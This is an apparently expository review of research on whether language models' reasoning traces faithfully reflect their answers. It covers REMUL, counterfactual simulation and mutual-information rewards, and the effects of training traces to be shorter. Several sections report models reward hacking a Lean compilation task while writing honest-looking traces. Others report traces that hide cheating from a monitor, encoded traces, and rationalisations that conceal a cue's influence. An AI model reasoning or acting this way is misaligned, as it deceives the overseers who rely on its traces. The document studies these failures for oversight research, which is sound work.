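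They put examples of faithful traces in the prompt, which usually raised faithfulness but often lowered accuracy. They also finetuned models on such traces. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where "most faithful traces" means that the researchers sampled ten traces per question, took the best of each ten and then trained on the highest-scoring of those:

| Finetuning data | LogiQA accuracy | LogiQA faithfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA faithfulness |
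|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0.40 | 64% | 0.30 |
| Most faithful traces | 45% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.35 |
| Questions and answers without traces | 38% | 0.38 | 83% | 0.35 |

LogiQA tests deductive reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The 2-point losses from training on faithful traces may be noise, since each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 5 points. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the same training left faithfulness at 0.64 and lowered accuracy from 60% to 58%, also within the uncertainty. Llama-3-8B did worse, losing about 20% in accuracy on TruthfulQA when its traces became more faithful. Training on answers alone raised accuracy greatly on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, so it isn't a dependable way to recover accuracy.

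The remaining approach was activation editing, an earlier method related to the steering in the REMUL comparison. Ley and colleagues looked for attention heads (small components of a model that draw on earlier tokens) whose activity predicted a faithful trace, then shifted that activity in the direction associated with faithfulness. Accuracy dropped, faithfulness barely improved, and the best settings differed between datasets.

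These results are weak evidence about current models. Sun and colleagues later got better results with a similar method. They also trained each model on its own most faithful traces, and accuracy on science questions rose in every configuration. In both studies, the model learned to imitate selected text. REMUL and the methods below instead check what happens when another model, or the model itself, uses the trace.

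### Predicting what the model would have done

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's trace if it helps a second model, the *simulator*, predict the first model's behaviour on a different prompt. Most of their prompts contain a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. The simulator reads this prompt, the trace and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.

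Suppose a model answers B when told that a professor favours B, but would answer A without that cue. If the model argues for B in its trace and never mentions the professor, the simulator will probably predict that it would also answer B without the cue, and be wrong. If the model writes that the evidence points to A but that it will defer to the professor, the simulator can predict A. Claiming to rely on a cue that has no effect also misleads the simulator, so the model can't succeed by always making that claim. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to stop deferring.

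When a trace fails this test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training then makes traces that pass more likely and traces that fail less likely. On cue-based questions, this method was about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone also lengthened the traces from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left their length almost unchanged.

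Hase and Potts measure success with the *G-mean*, the square root of the product of two rates: the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven. A simulator that detects 36% of the cue-driven answers and classifies all the others correctly scores √(0.36 × 1), or 60%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. A simulator that was given only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces. The gain also carried over to cues and datasets not used in training.

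Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points. In one test, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on ARC's science questions and then tested it on harder questions from MMLU-Pro, where written reasoning helps considerably. Accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%, while the G-mean rose from 61% to 84%. This fits the theoretical argument that making a trace complete need not reduce accuracy, because the model can keep its reasoning and add a sentence about the cue.

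Hase and Potts used larger models and questions with only two options, so their results don't show that this method reduces accuracy less than the matching reward does. For cue-based training, they also included many of the model's own outputs on cue-free questions to keep its behaviour on those questions stable, which probably protected accuracy. They didn't reward correctness, and they suspect that doing so would remove the remaining accuracy loss.

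The method raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. With more varied changes to the question, written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on general-knowledge questions from MMLU it didn't improve at all.

Another experiment suggests a reason. The researchers left the cue out of the original question and put it in the question that the simulator had to predict, so the model could only guess which cue to discuss in its trace. A reward of this kind therefore works best when the model can identify which features of the prompt need explaining.

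### Rewarding the link between trace and output

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. They measure this by *mutual information*, the average amount that someone who already knows the prompt learns about the output by reading the trace.

They prove that this information is necessary for monitoring. If *I* is the information that the trace gives about some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*). When *I* is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the gain can't exceed √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The information isn't sufficient, though, because it may concern a different property or be in a form that a real monitor can't decode.

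To estimate the quantity during training, the researchers use the 16 outputs that GRPO samples for each prompt. For an output *o* with trace *z* and prompt *x*, the estimate is

log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log (average of *p*(*o* | *z*ₖ, *x*) over all traces *z*ₖ in the group).

With four traces instead of 16, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the estimate would be 0, because the choice of trace wouldn't affect the output's probability. The researchers adjust the estimate for the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap it before adding it to the other rewards.

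The mutual-information reward may conflict with accuracy because it is high only when different traces lead to different outputs. If a multiple-choice question has one right answer and the model always gives it, every trace leads to the same output and earns almost no reward. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy was 81.6% with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with an ordinary task reward. This loss of almost 10 points may come from that particular run, because a conflict built into the reward should also have lowered accuracy when they told the model how the grader worked. In that case, its accuracy with the mutual-information reward was 91.3% under one prompt and 90.0% under another.

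Where the task reward has a loophole, the same objective can make a model more accurate. In one task, the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a formal language, and earns a reward if the result compiles. It can cheat by writing something trivial that compiles but doesn't capture the statement. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B at the end of training:

| Reward | Cheated | Genuinely correct | Monitor's accuracy |
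|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 83.2% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Compiles, and a monitor sees no cheating in the trace | 97.6% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| The same, plus mutual information | 18.4% | 15.2% | 51.4% |

At the start, the model cheated in about 5% of its outputs. A reward for traces that look honest made both the cheating and the monitor's errors worse. Adding mutual information reversed most of the damage, but the monitor was still right only about half the time.

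When the task reward had no loophole and the researchers used no monitor, the mutual information objective could lower the share of correct answers in both programming and mathematics. Careful tuning removed most of this drop. How much the objective lowers accuracy therefore depends heavily on what else the training rewards.

In a programming task, an autorater scored the reasoning traces 0.8 out of 4 for coverage with the task reward alone and 2.6 with the monitor and mutual-information rewards added. Legibility was close to 4 in both cases, so the traces from the task reward alone were easy to read but left out most of the reasoning.

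The mutual-information reward is estimated from the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model understands would earn a high reward. In an experiment designed to encourage such codes, a 3-billion-parameter model had to solve equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. One of five runs with this reward produced heavily encoded traces, though that model then failed at the equations. Listeners could help prevent such codes, because under the matching reward a code they can't read earns no points beyond the matches they would get from the question alone. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are both speakers and listeners and could read their own codes, so the other listeners matter for this protection.

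### Should developers reward traces at all?

Korbak and colleagues describe the monitorability of traces as fragile, and this concern applies to every method in this section. Once a reward depends on the text of a trace, training favours whatever text earns it, whether or not that text reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, in the middle row of the table above, rewarding traces without signs of cheating produced more cheating and fewer signs of it. A developer who doesn't base rewards on the text of traces at least avoids teaching the model to write for its overseer.

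In the top row, no reward depended on the trace, yet the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17%. Anwar and colleagues found the same with a Qwen model in this task and in a mathematics task. The models wrote reasoning that looked honest, then gave outputs that exploited the loophole. Avoiding rewards on the trace therefore isn't enough to keep it informative, which weakens the case for leaving traces alone. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a suitable reward can preserve monitorability under pressure. The tasks had deliberate loopholes, so the results don't show how quickly traces deteriorate in ordinary training.

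The best defence of REMUL is that listener agreement tests how a reasoning trace works when another model uses it, whereas a monitor's approval depends on how the trace looks. Each listener continues from the speaker's trace, and the speaker is rewarded only if the listener reaches the same answer. Listeners don't judge whether the reasoning is honest or well written, so a polished trace that leads them to a different answer gets a lower reward than a plain one that leads them to the speaker's.

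This defence is sound but incomplete, because listeners can also follow a rationalisation. The model that switched its answer to Saturn because of the user's remark justified the answer by the planet's low density. If the listeners follow that argument, the speaker earns nine points, and it would earn no more for admitting that the remark had changed its answer. The matching reward therefore gives no direct incentive to disclose a hidden influence. It also rewards wrong answers backed by persuasive arguments, as the sneaky prover's reward did.

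Counterfactual simulation deals with this problem more directly. Its reward depends on correctly predicting what the model answers when the cue is absent, and a convincing explanation that omits the cue leads to a wrong prediction. But the method protects only against the kinds of influence that developers thought to include, as the results for cues against an option illustrate.

REMUL still needs an important test, because Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on reasoning puzzles that gave the speaker no reason to hide anything. The test would be to train with the matching reward on a task that has a loophole, then check whether an independent monitor can still detect the cheating. The result would show whether listener agreement keeps traces informative when the model can gain by leaving things out.

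## Masked supervised finetuning as the correctness step

The matching reward lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, and adding a correct-answer reward to the same run didn't restore it. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore train for correctness in a separate stage, after reinforcement learning ends. They finetune the model to give the right answer after a trace, using a loss that ignores the trace tokens.

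### The loss

Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the trace and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the tokens of the right answer. Averaged over the answer, the masked loss is

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs from *t* = 1 to *n*. Each term depends on the probability of one answer token, given the prompt, the whole trace and the answer tokens before it. Ordinary SFT would add one such term for every token of the trace. The mask multiplies those extra terms by zero.

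Suppose a trace has 400 tokens and the answer has 4. Ordinary SFT averages the loss over all 404 tokens, so only about 1% of the terms concern the answer. If the trace tokens have an average loss of 0.30 and the model gives each answer token a probability of 0.5, the overall loss is 0.304. Raising the probability of each answer token to 0.9 lowers the overall loss only to 0.298. The same change lowers the masked loss, which averages over only the answer tokens, from 0.69 to 0.11.

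A developer could give the answer more weight without a mask, for instance by multiplying its four loss terms by 100, but the model would still learn to imitate the trace. REMUL's first stage has already changed how the model writes traces, and training on the trace's 400 loss terms per example could overwrite that change.

Training with the mask may still change the model's traces, even though the loss includes no target for them. The same weights produce both the trace and the answer, and the model has to process the trace to predict the answer. Training on the answer therefore adjusts weights that the model will use the next time it writes a trace.

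### Training and merging the adapter

The second stage starts from the weights that GRPO produced. Sivakumaran and colleagues freeze these weights and train a LoRA adapter of rank 32 for five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The adapter's scaling factor is 128, which under the usual convention multiplies its output by 128 ÷ 32 = 4. After training, they merge the adapter into the weights.

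The stage needs no listeners, but the mask itself saves little computation because the model still has to process the masked tokens. If the researchers used one trace for each of their 1,250 training questions, and each example had the lengths given above, five epochs would include 2.5 million masked trace tokens and 25,000 answer tokens that count in the loss.

Sivakumaran and colleagues call this step "correctness regularization", using the term loosely. A regulariser is normally a penalty that applies throughout training. REMUL's first stage includes such a penalty, a small one for moving too far from the starting model. Masked finetuning begins only after the matching reward is no longer used, so no single update trades one objective against the other.

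Masked supervised finetuning avoids the stalled learning of the combined reward, but it doesn't protect the earlier gains in faithfulness. The masked loss does not reward traces that listeners can follow, so it still falls when an update makes the right answer more likely and the trace less faithful. Only the small adapter and short training limit how much faithfulness drops.

### The precedent in Thinkless

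Sivakumaran and colleagues cite *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) as a precedent. This method trains a model to decide when to reason at length. The model begins each response with a control token that selects either a short answer or a long trace. A correct short response receives a reward of 1, a correct long one receives slightly less, and any wrong response receives −1.

Ordinary GRPO handles this badly because it averages over all the tokens in a response. The control token has a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token response and about 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token response, so the model learns 20 times more slowly from its choice to reason at length. When Fang and colleagues trained a model this way, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in each update were long traces within 120 updates.

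They solved this by giving the control token a fixed weight of 1/1,000, whatever the length of the response, and averaging the other tokens separately. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model then reasoned at length on 13% of grade-school problems and on every AIME competition problem. It scored 84.2% on the grade-school problems, compared with 83.5% for the model it started from, and 81.8% on MATH-500, a harder set, compared with 86.1%. A larger weight of 0.5 made the model choose between long reasoning and short answers sooner, before it had learned how many problems it could solve with short answers.

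*Thinkless* supports one part of the reasoning behind REMUL: that a long response can outweigh the few tokens that matter most for a particular goal. It doesn't support the mask itself, because Fang and colleagues train on every token of the trace and don't measure faithfulness. They also pursue both of their goals in a single reinforcement-learning run. A closer adaptation would apply the matching reward to the trace tokens and the correctness reward to the answer tokens within one GRPO run. Sivakumaran and colleagues don't compare against such a run.

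### Which traces does the model learn from?

The masked loss always asks for the right answer, but the trace in the context may lead to a wrong one. Suppose 80% of the training traces reach the right answer. After such a trace, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98. After the other traces, it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.02. If each answer is a single token, the loss at the start of training is:

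| The trace leads to | Share of examples | Loss per example | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 80% | 0.02 | 2% |
| A wrong answer | 20% | 3.91 | 98% |

Nearly all the loss comes from traces that contradict the target. The model can reduce this loss by working out the answer from the prompt or memorising it over five epochs. It might also learn to spot the mistake in the trace, but only silently, after the trace has ended. In each case, the model's written reasoning doesn't support its answer. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in small models trained from scratch, which learned to ignore their traces when the prompts were a more reliable guide to the answer.

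Sivakumaran and colleagues don't say whether they removed the traces that led to wrong answers. Removing them would avoid this problem but leave the model little to learn, because a trace that ends with the right answer already makes that answer very likely. The loss would be small, though it could still have a large effect. AdamW, the optimiser they used, divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so even weak gradients can move the weights if they keep pointing the same way. Still, the rise in accuracy would be harder to explain if those traces had been removed.

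The dependence scores suggest that the model did not learn to ignore its traces in general. After the full procedure, both scores were higher on average than before any training, but lower than after the matching reward alone. The adding-mistakes AOC fell by about 0.01 on each of the four test sets, and the early-answering AOC fell by 0.005 to 0.039. These drops are what one would expect if masked finetuning slightly weakened the link between trace and answer.

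The rise in accuracy could also explain the fall in the early-answering score. Qwen3 gained 5.0 points on average in the second stage. If the AOC curves plot accuracy, an equal gain at every cut would lower the AOC by 0.050, but the average early-answering score fell by only 0.021. Without knowing how the researchers calculated the scores, we can't tell whether dependence fell a little or rose.

Causal mediation analysis would be a better test because it separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. A researcher could write a trace without the hint, add the hint to the prompt while keeping that trace, and measure how often the answer changes. If it changed more often after masked finetuning than before, the training would have strengthened the shortcut. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends this kind of analysis, along with tests that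 corrupt the trace.

### What the full procedure achieved

These are the average changes from the untrained model on the four test sets. The AOC and legibility figures are for Qwen3-14B:

| Measure | Matching reward only | Full REMUL | Correctness reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 accuracy (points) | −3.2 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Phi-4 accuracy (points) | −2.2 | +1.5 | about +3 |
| Qwen3 hint usage (points) | +4.1 | +2.5 | −2.3 |
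| Phi-4 hint usage (points) | +3.7 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Early-answering AOC | +0.054 | +0.033 | −0.040 |
| Adding-mistakes AOC | +0.042 | +0.031 | −0.018 |
| Legibility (points) | +1.5 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

The second stage raised accuracy by 5.0 points for Qwen3 and 3.7 for Phi-4. It also reversed about a third of the models' gain in hint usage, and between a quarter and two fifths of Qwen3's gains in AOC and legibility.

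REMUL therefore eases the trade-off without removing it. Both models ended up more accurate than before training, but the legibility tax is measured against training for correctness alone, and REMUL still scores lower than that by about 1.0 point for Qwen3 and 1.5 for Phi-4. A developer would choose the correctness reward if only accuracy mattered, or stop after the first stage if only these faithfulness scores did.

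Some individual results differ from the averages. On MuSR's murder mysteries, the early-answering AOC fell from 0.332 to 0.325, slightly below the untrained model. MAT-Steer, which only shifts the model's internal activity, scored higher than REMUL on that measure for both MuSR (0.336) and BBEH (0.644 against 0.626). Legibility rose on three of the test sets, most on ZebraLogicBench (from 93.4% to 95.8%), but fell on FOLIO (from 93.1% to 92.8%).

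Sivakumaran and colleagues also checked calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The average error fell from 0.225 to 0.217, the same as after the matching reward alone. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't test for the most likely side effect of the second stage. Masked finetuning raises the probability of the answer tokens, and those probabilities could become too high relative to the model's accuracy while its stated confidence stays the same.

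### How certain is the accuracy gain?

The test sets differ greatly in size, and so does the uncertainty of each result. The standard error below is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the two models had answered separate samples of questions:

| Test set | Questions | Untrained Qwen3 | Full REMUL | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 120 | 31.3% | 33.3% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
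| ZebraLogicBench | 3,259 | 32.6% | 35.7% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| FOLIO | 202 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 2.0 | 4.2 |

An average gain of 1.8 points implies that accuracy on MuSR hardly changed. Only the ZebraLogicBench result is distinguishable from chance, at about 2.6 standard errors. The gain on BBEH amounts to two or three of its 120 questions. The overall average gives BBEH as much weight as ZebraLogicBench (3,259 questions), so its standard error is about 2.1 points, which is larger than the average gain.

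The true uncertainty is probably smaller. Both models answered the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects them similarly. Some of the accuracy figures also don't correspond to a whole number of questions (65.8% of MuSR's 250 questions is 164.5), so they are probably averages over several samples per question, which would reduce the noise further. Neither the shared questions nor the averaging reduces the variation between training runs.

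ZebraLogicBench provides much better evidence that the second stage itself raised accuracy. The model scored 28.9% after the matching reward and 35.7% after the full procedure, a rise of 6.8 points, or nearly six standard errors. The training questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, so memorising answers to the test puzzles can't explain the gain.

It is less clear how the model improved. It may write better traces, or it may give better answers after traces of the same quality. Giving each version of the model the other's traces would help distinguish these possibilities. If the finished model scored 35.7% with its own traces but only 29% with those from the first stage, the improvement would be in the reasoning. If it scored about 35% with either set, the improvement would be in how it gets from a trace to an answer, and the traces would explain its success less well than the accuracy figures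 suggest.

### The missing comparisons

To find out what the mask contributes, one would have to vary both the starting model and the second stage. Sivakumaran and colleagues report accuracy for three of the six combinations. For Qwen3, relative to the untrained model, these are:

| Second stage | Starting from the untrained model | Starting after the matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3.2 |
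| Masked finetuning | not tested | +1.8 |
| Ordinary SFT on trace and answer | not tested | not tested |

Applying masked finetuning to the base model, without first training it on the matching reward, would show whether the second stage fully reverses the accuracy loss from the first. If masked finetuning also raised the base model's accuracy by 5.0 points, the matching reward would still lower final accuracy by 3.2 points, because the model trained with both stages is only 1.8 points better than the base model. If it raised the base model's accuracy by only 1.8 points, the second stage would have repaired all of the damage from the first.

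The correctness-only model can't replace this comparison because it was trained with GRPO, which changes the trace as well as the answer, and it had no second stage. Some of REMUL's accuracy may come simply from five more epochs of training with the right answers.

Comparing masked finetuning with ordinary SFT would show whether the mask protects faithfulness. The result would depend on which traces the model learned from. If it learned from all the traces sampled from it, ordinary SFT would at first have little average effect on its reasoning, because the updates from different traces would cancel out. If it learned only from traces that reached the right answer, ordinary SFT would make successful reasoning more likely, much as the correctness reward does. This could raise accuracy more than masked finetuning, since the model would learn from the steps as well as the answer. It could also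 undo the faithfulness gains, because the correctness reward lowered hint usage and both AOC scores.

Until someone runs these comparisons, the evidence supports a second stage of finetuning on correct answers after training with the matching reward, but it doesn't show that this stage needs a mask.

### Changing the listeners and the training questions

Sivakumaran and colleagues did test replacing the mixed group of listeners with three copies of Qwen3. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 33.3% to 33.6% on BBEH and from 35.7% to 35.4% on ZebraLogicBench. The mixture of models therefore seems to matter little for accuracy, though it may affect hint usage.

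With a single listener chosen at random, accuracy ended slightly below the untrained model's, at 29.2% on BBEH and 32.0% on ZebraLogicBench. The researchers present these runs as variants of REMUL, so they presumably included masked finetuning. If they did, the second stage doesn't always restore a model's starting accuracy. How much accuracy it recovers may depend on how much the first stage lowered it.

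The choice of where to cut the traces for the listeners made little difference. Cutting at sentence ends instead of line breaks raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points on three test sets and left it unchanged on MuSR. Hint usage was slightly higher on some sets and 1.3 points lower on MuSR.

Changing the training questions had a larger effect. The researchers trained another Qwen3 model on 1,000 questions from FOLIO's own training set and compared the results on FOLIO's test questions:

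| Model | Accuracy | Hint usage | Early-answering AOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 75.3% | 63.0% | 0.284 |
| REMUL trained on BIG-Bench Hard | 77.3% | 64.6% | 0.332 |
| REMUL trained on FOLIO | 83.0% | 61.3% | 0.292 |

Training on similar questions raised accuracy by another 5.7 points, but most of the AOC gain disappeared. The drop in hint usage is too small to interpret. If around 100 answers changed, as in the other runs, the drop amounts to about two answers.

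One explanation is that masked finetuning on FOLIO taught the model to recognise the answer from the type of question, which would reduce its dependence on the trace. The model may also have learned less from the matching reward, because listeners can often match the speaker on FOLIO without much help from its trace. The dataset has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), and untrained Qwen3 already gets three quarters of the questions right. A score from the same FOLIO run before masked finetuning would help to separate these explanations. The researchers take the result as a reason to use varied training data. Developers who use REMUL on a narrow task might get a more accurate model with very little of the gain in faithfulness.

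### Shorter traces

Sivakumaran and colleagues describe REMUL's traces as more concise and direct, but the change in length is small. Qwen3's output became 3% shorter on average across four benchmarks. It was 5.9% shorter on BBEH, 0.8% on ZebraLogicBench and 8.0% on FOLIO, but 2.6% longer on MuSR.

The listeners also wrote 8% less on average when they continued a trace from its halfway point, but the change varied widely. Phi-4 wrote 23% less on FOLIO and 14% more on MuSR, while Ministral wrote 27% less on MuSR and 25% more on FOLIO. If REMUL consistently made traces easier to continue, the listeners' results would probably agree more.

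Backtracking phrases fell by about 15% on BBEH and FOLIO, more than trace length did. They fell much less on ZebraLogicBench (from 4.76 to 4.57 per trace) and MuSR (from 4.02 to 3.78). The list of phrases includes "Maybe" and "Hmm", so the count measures hesitation as well as real changes of direction. The researchers compare only the untrained model with the finished one, so their results don't show which of the two stages shortened the traces.

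Shorter traces are easier to read, but they might leave out something that influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with much stronger pressure on length. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit and scores what remains.
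- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty gives correct responses a higher reward when they are shorter than others for the same problem.

L1 counts as three settings, one each for targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Across three models, there are 15 settings in all.

Other models predicted the trained model's answer to a related question, first without its trace and then with it, and the faithfulness score measures how much the trace helped. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33%. The untrained models scored between 30% and 38%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

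The main cause was inconsistency. If a model gives its most common answer in only 60% of repeated attempts, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured consistency by asking each model the same questions ten times. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only loosely with trace length (0.46). With the group length penalty, Qwen3-8B's traces became 65% shorter and its faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

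Inconsistent predictions can make a model's reasoning less faithful, as in a task where Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before training, it predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose level was in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, its traces still emphasised glucose, but it predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose and only 91% of those in the diabetic range. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

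Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness is debatable, because a trace might correctly describe what led to one answer even if the model would answer differently next time. For Olmo3-7B, L1 training lowered the average score from 38% to about 21%, but inconsistency also lowered the highest possible score from about 73% to as little as 47%. If those low figures come from the same setting, the average fell from 53% of the highest possible score to 45%, a much smaller drop. Either way, the model's behaviour becomes harder for an overseer to predict.

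Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added cues to the prompts, such as information about the user's political views, and had another model look for their influence in the trace. This monitor could still detect sycophancy when traces were up to 70% shorter. It did much worse on medical questions with misleading cues, but only when L1 had the lowest target, where its score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

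In one of these questions, a 15-year-old develops muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery, and the right treatment is dantrolene. A sentence added to the question gives cyproheptadine as doctors' most common choice. Both the untrained Qwen3-8B and the version with the lowest target answered cyproheptadine. The untrained model cited the added sentence as its reason, while the trained one gave only a medical argument. The size of such losses depended on how much training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length, not on their absolute length. Olmo3-7B's traces at the lowest target were longer than Qwen3-8B's after ThinkPrune, but the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo3-7B and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B.

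REMUL shortens traces by 3%, compared with 29% to 75% in most of these examples, so it is unlikely to cause the loss of monitorability that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found under heavy compression. But their results also mean that shorter traces are not evidence of greater faithfulness. Whether REMUL made the model's answers more or less consistent matters more, and Sivakumaran and colleagues don't report this. Asking the model each question ten times before masked finetuning and ten times after would measure the change.

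## Experiments on answer-only losses and blocked shortcuts

### Does training on answers leave the trace alone?

Sivakumaran and colleagues write that masked finetuning "avoids directly altering the reasoning trace". It can still alter later traces indirectly, because the model generates them with the same weights that training updates.

A single layer shows why the change can't stay confined to the answer. The layer multiplies the model's internal activity at every token by the same weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the activity at an answer token, written as a list of numbers, and let *g* be the change in the layer's output that would lower the loss there. One training step adds a small multiple of *g* × *a*ᵀ to *W*. At a trace token with activity *t*, this also moves the layer's output in the direction *g*, by an amount proportional to *a* · *t*, so the output there stays the same only if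 *a* · *t* is zero. If *a* = (1, 2) and *t* = (2, 1), then *a* · *t* is 4 and *a* · *a* is 5, so the output at the trace token moves 80% as far as the output at the answer token.

Experiments confirm that training on outputs can change traces. Some developers have tried to keep traces honest by giving the monitor used in training only the model's output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that such training can still produce traces in which a monitor can't detect bad behaviour. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its traces look safe too. Also, the model writes its output after the trace, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, and reinforcement learning then reinforces both. The paper introduces two mitigations, which gave a Pareto improvement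 in monitorability and task performance over regular training, meaning that one improved without a loss in the other.

Only part of this carries over to REMUL's second stage. Masked supervised finetuning computes no loss on the trace, so it can't reinforce a trace for leading to a good answer. Training on answers could still change the trace, because the same weights produce both. But REMUL's targets are answers to logic puzzles, which don't look safe or unsafe, so it isn't obvious what habit would spread to the trace. The risk would be greater if a developer used masked finetuning to teach answers that a reviewer finds acceptable.

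In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) used supervised finetuning to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, commonsense questions or grade-school mathematics. The medical and commonsense targets contained only answers. The mathematics targets included worked steps, because training on answers alone hadn't raised accuracy. The researchers then asked the finetuned models to reason in writing.

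After training, all three models were less accurate at grade-school mathematics when they reasoned in writing, and Llama's accuracy fell most. When the GPT models answered directly, their accuracy generally improved. Llama also became less faithful after training on the medical or commonsense questions: its answers from shortened traces matched its final answers more often than before. This happened with adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32, and REMUL uses rank 32. Faithfulness barely changed for the two GPT models, so the average decline that Lobo and colleagues report comes mainly from Llama, the smallest model.

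One of Llama's traces shows how badly finetuning can damage the model's reasoning. The question describes a man with a painful eye and blurry vision. Before finetuning, the model considered his contact lenses and a photograph of the eye and concluded that he had herpes simplex keratitis, though it then chose the option for herpes zoster. After finetuning, it repeated for at least seven steps that the patient was complaining about his eye and needed immediate attention, so its answer could hardly have depended on that reasoning.

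The danger for REMUL is probably smaller than these results suggest. Lobo and colleagues left the trace out of the context, so they trained their models to take the shortcut of going straight from the question to the answer. REMUL keeps the trace in the context and uses larger models that already reason at length.

Discarding training traces that end on a wrong answer wouldn't remove every mismatch between the written steps and the answer. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), correct answers to grade-school problems, especially harder ones, often come with invalid traces, even when the model has no monitor to evade. Masked finetuning on such a trace would raise the probability of an answer that the written steps don't support.

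### CASE: a target that fits the trace

In *CASE* (Causal Alignment and Structural Enforcement), Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also compute losses on answers alone, but they choose each answer to fit the trace. They try to make the prompt affect the answer only through the trace, using special training data and a block on attention when the model answers.

The training data consist of four datasets. Suppose a question asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. A correct trace converts 85 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes and reaches 11:05. A false one converts it to 1 hour 15 minutes and reaches 10:55. CASE would use them like this:

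| Dataset | Question | Trace | Target answer | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | As written | Correct | 11:05 | Trace and answer |
| Counterfactual trace | As written | False | 10:55 | Answer only |
| Biased question | Adds that an MIT professor believes the answer is 10:55 | Correct | 11:05 | Answer only |
| Empty question | Removed, with the answer options kept | Correct | 11:05 | Answer only |

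DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote both the correct and the false traces. The full loss is the sum of the losses on the four datasets. The loss must exclude the false traces, because otherwise the model would learn to write false reasoning.

REMUL's target is 11:05 regardless of the trace. Suppose that after the false trace the model gives 10:55 a probability of 0.95 and 11:05 a probability of 0.03. REMUL's loss is −ln 0.03, or 3.5, and the model can reduce it only by departing from what it has written. CASE's loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05, because the model's output already nearly matches CASE's target.

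Pairing the same question with two traces also prevents a model from reaching a low loss by ignoring the traces, which it could do if trained on the standard examples alone. If the standard and counterfactual examples are equally common, a model that uses only the question can do no better than give each of the two answers a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that follows the trace can bring the loss close to zero.

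The drawback of CASE's answer-only losses is that they can't correct the model's reasoning. Their target always agrees with the trace, so they don't train the model to avoid false steps. Any gain in accuracy has to come mainly from the standard dataset, where the model imitates correct traces. REMUL can raise accuracy without giving the model examples of better reasoning, but the model may reach the additional correct answers without using the trace.

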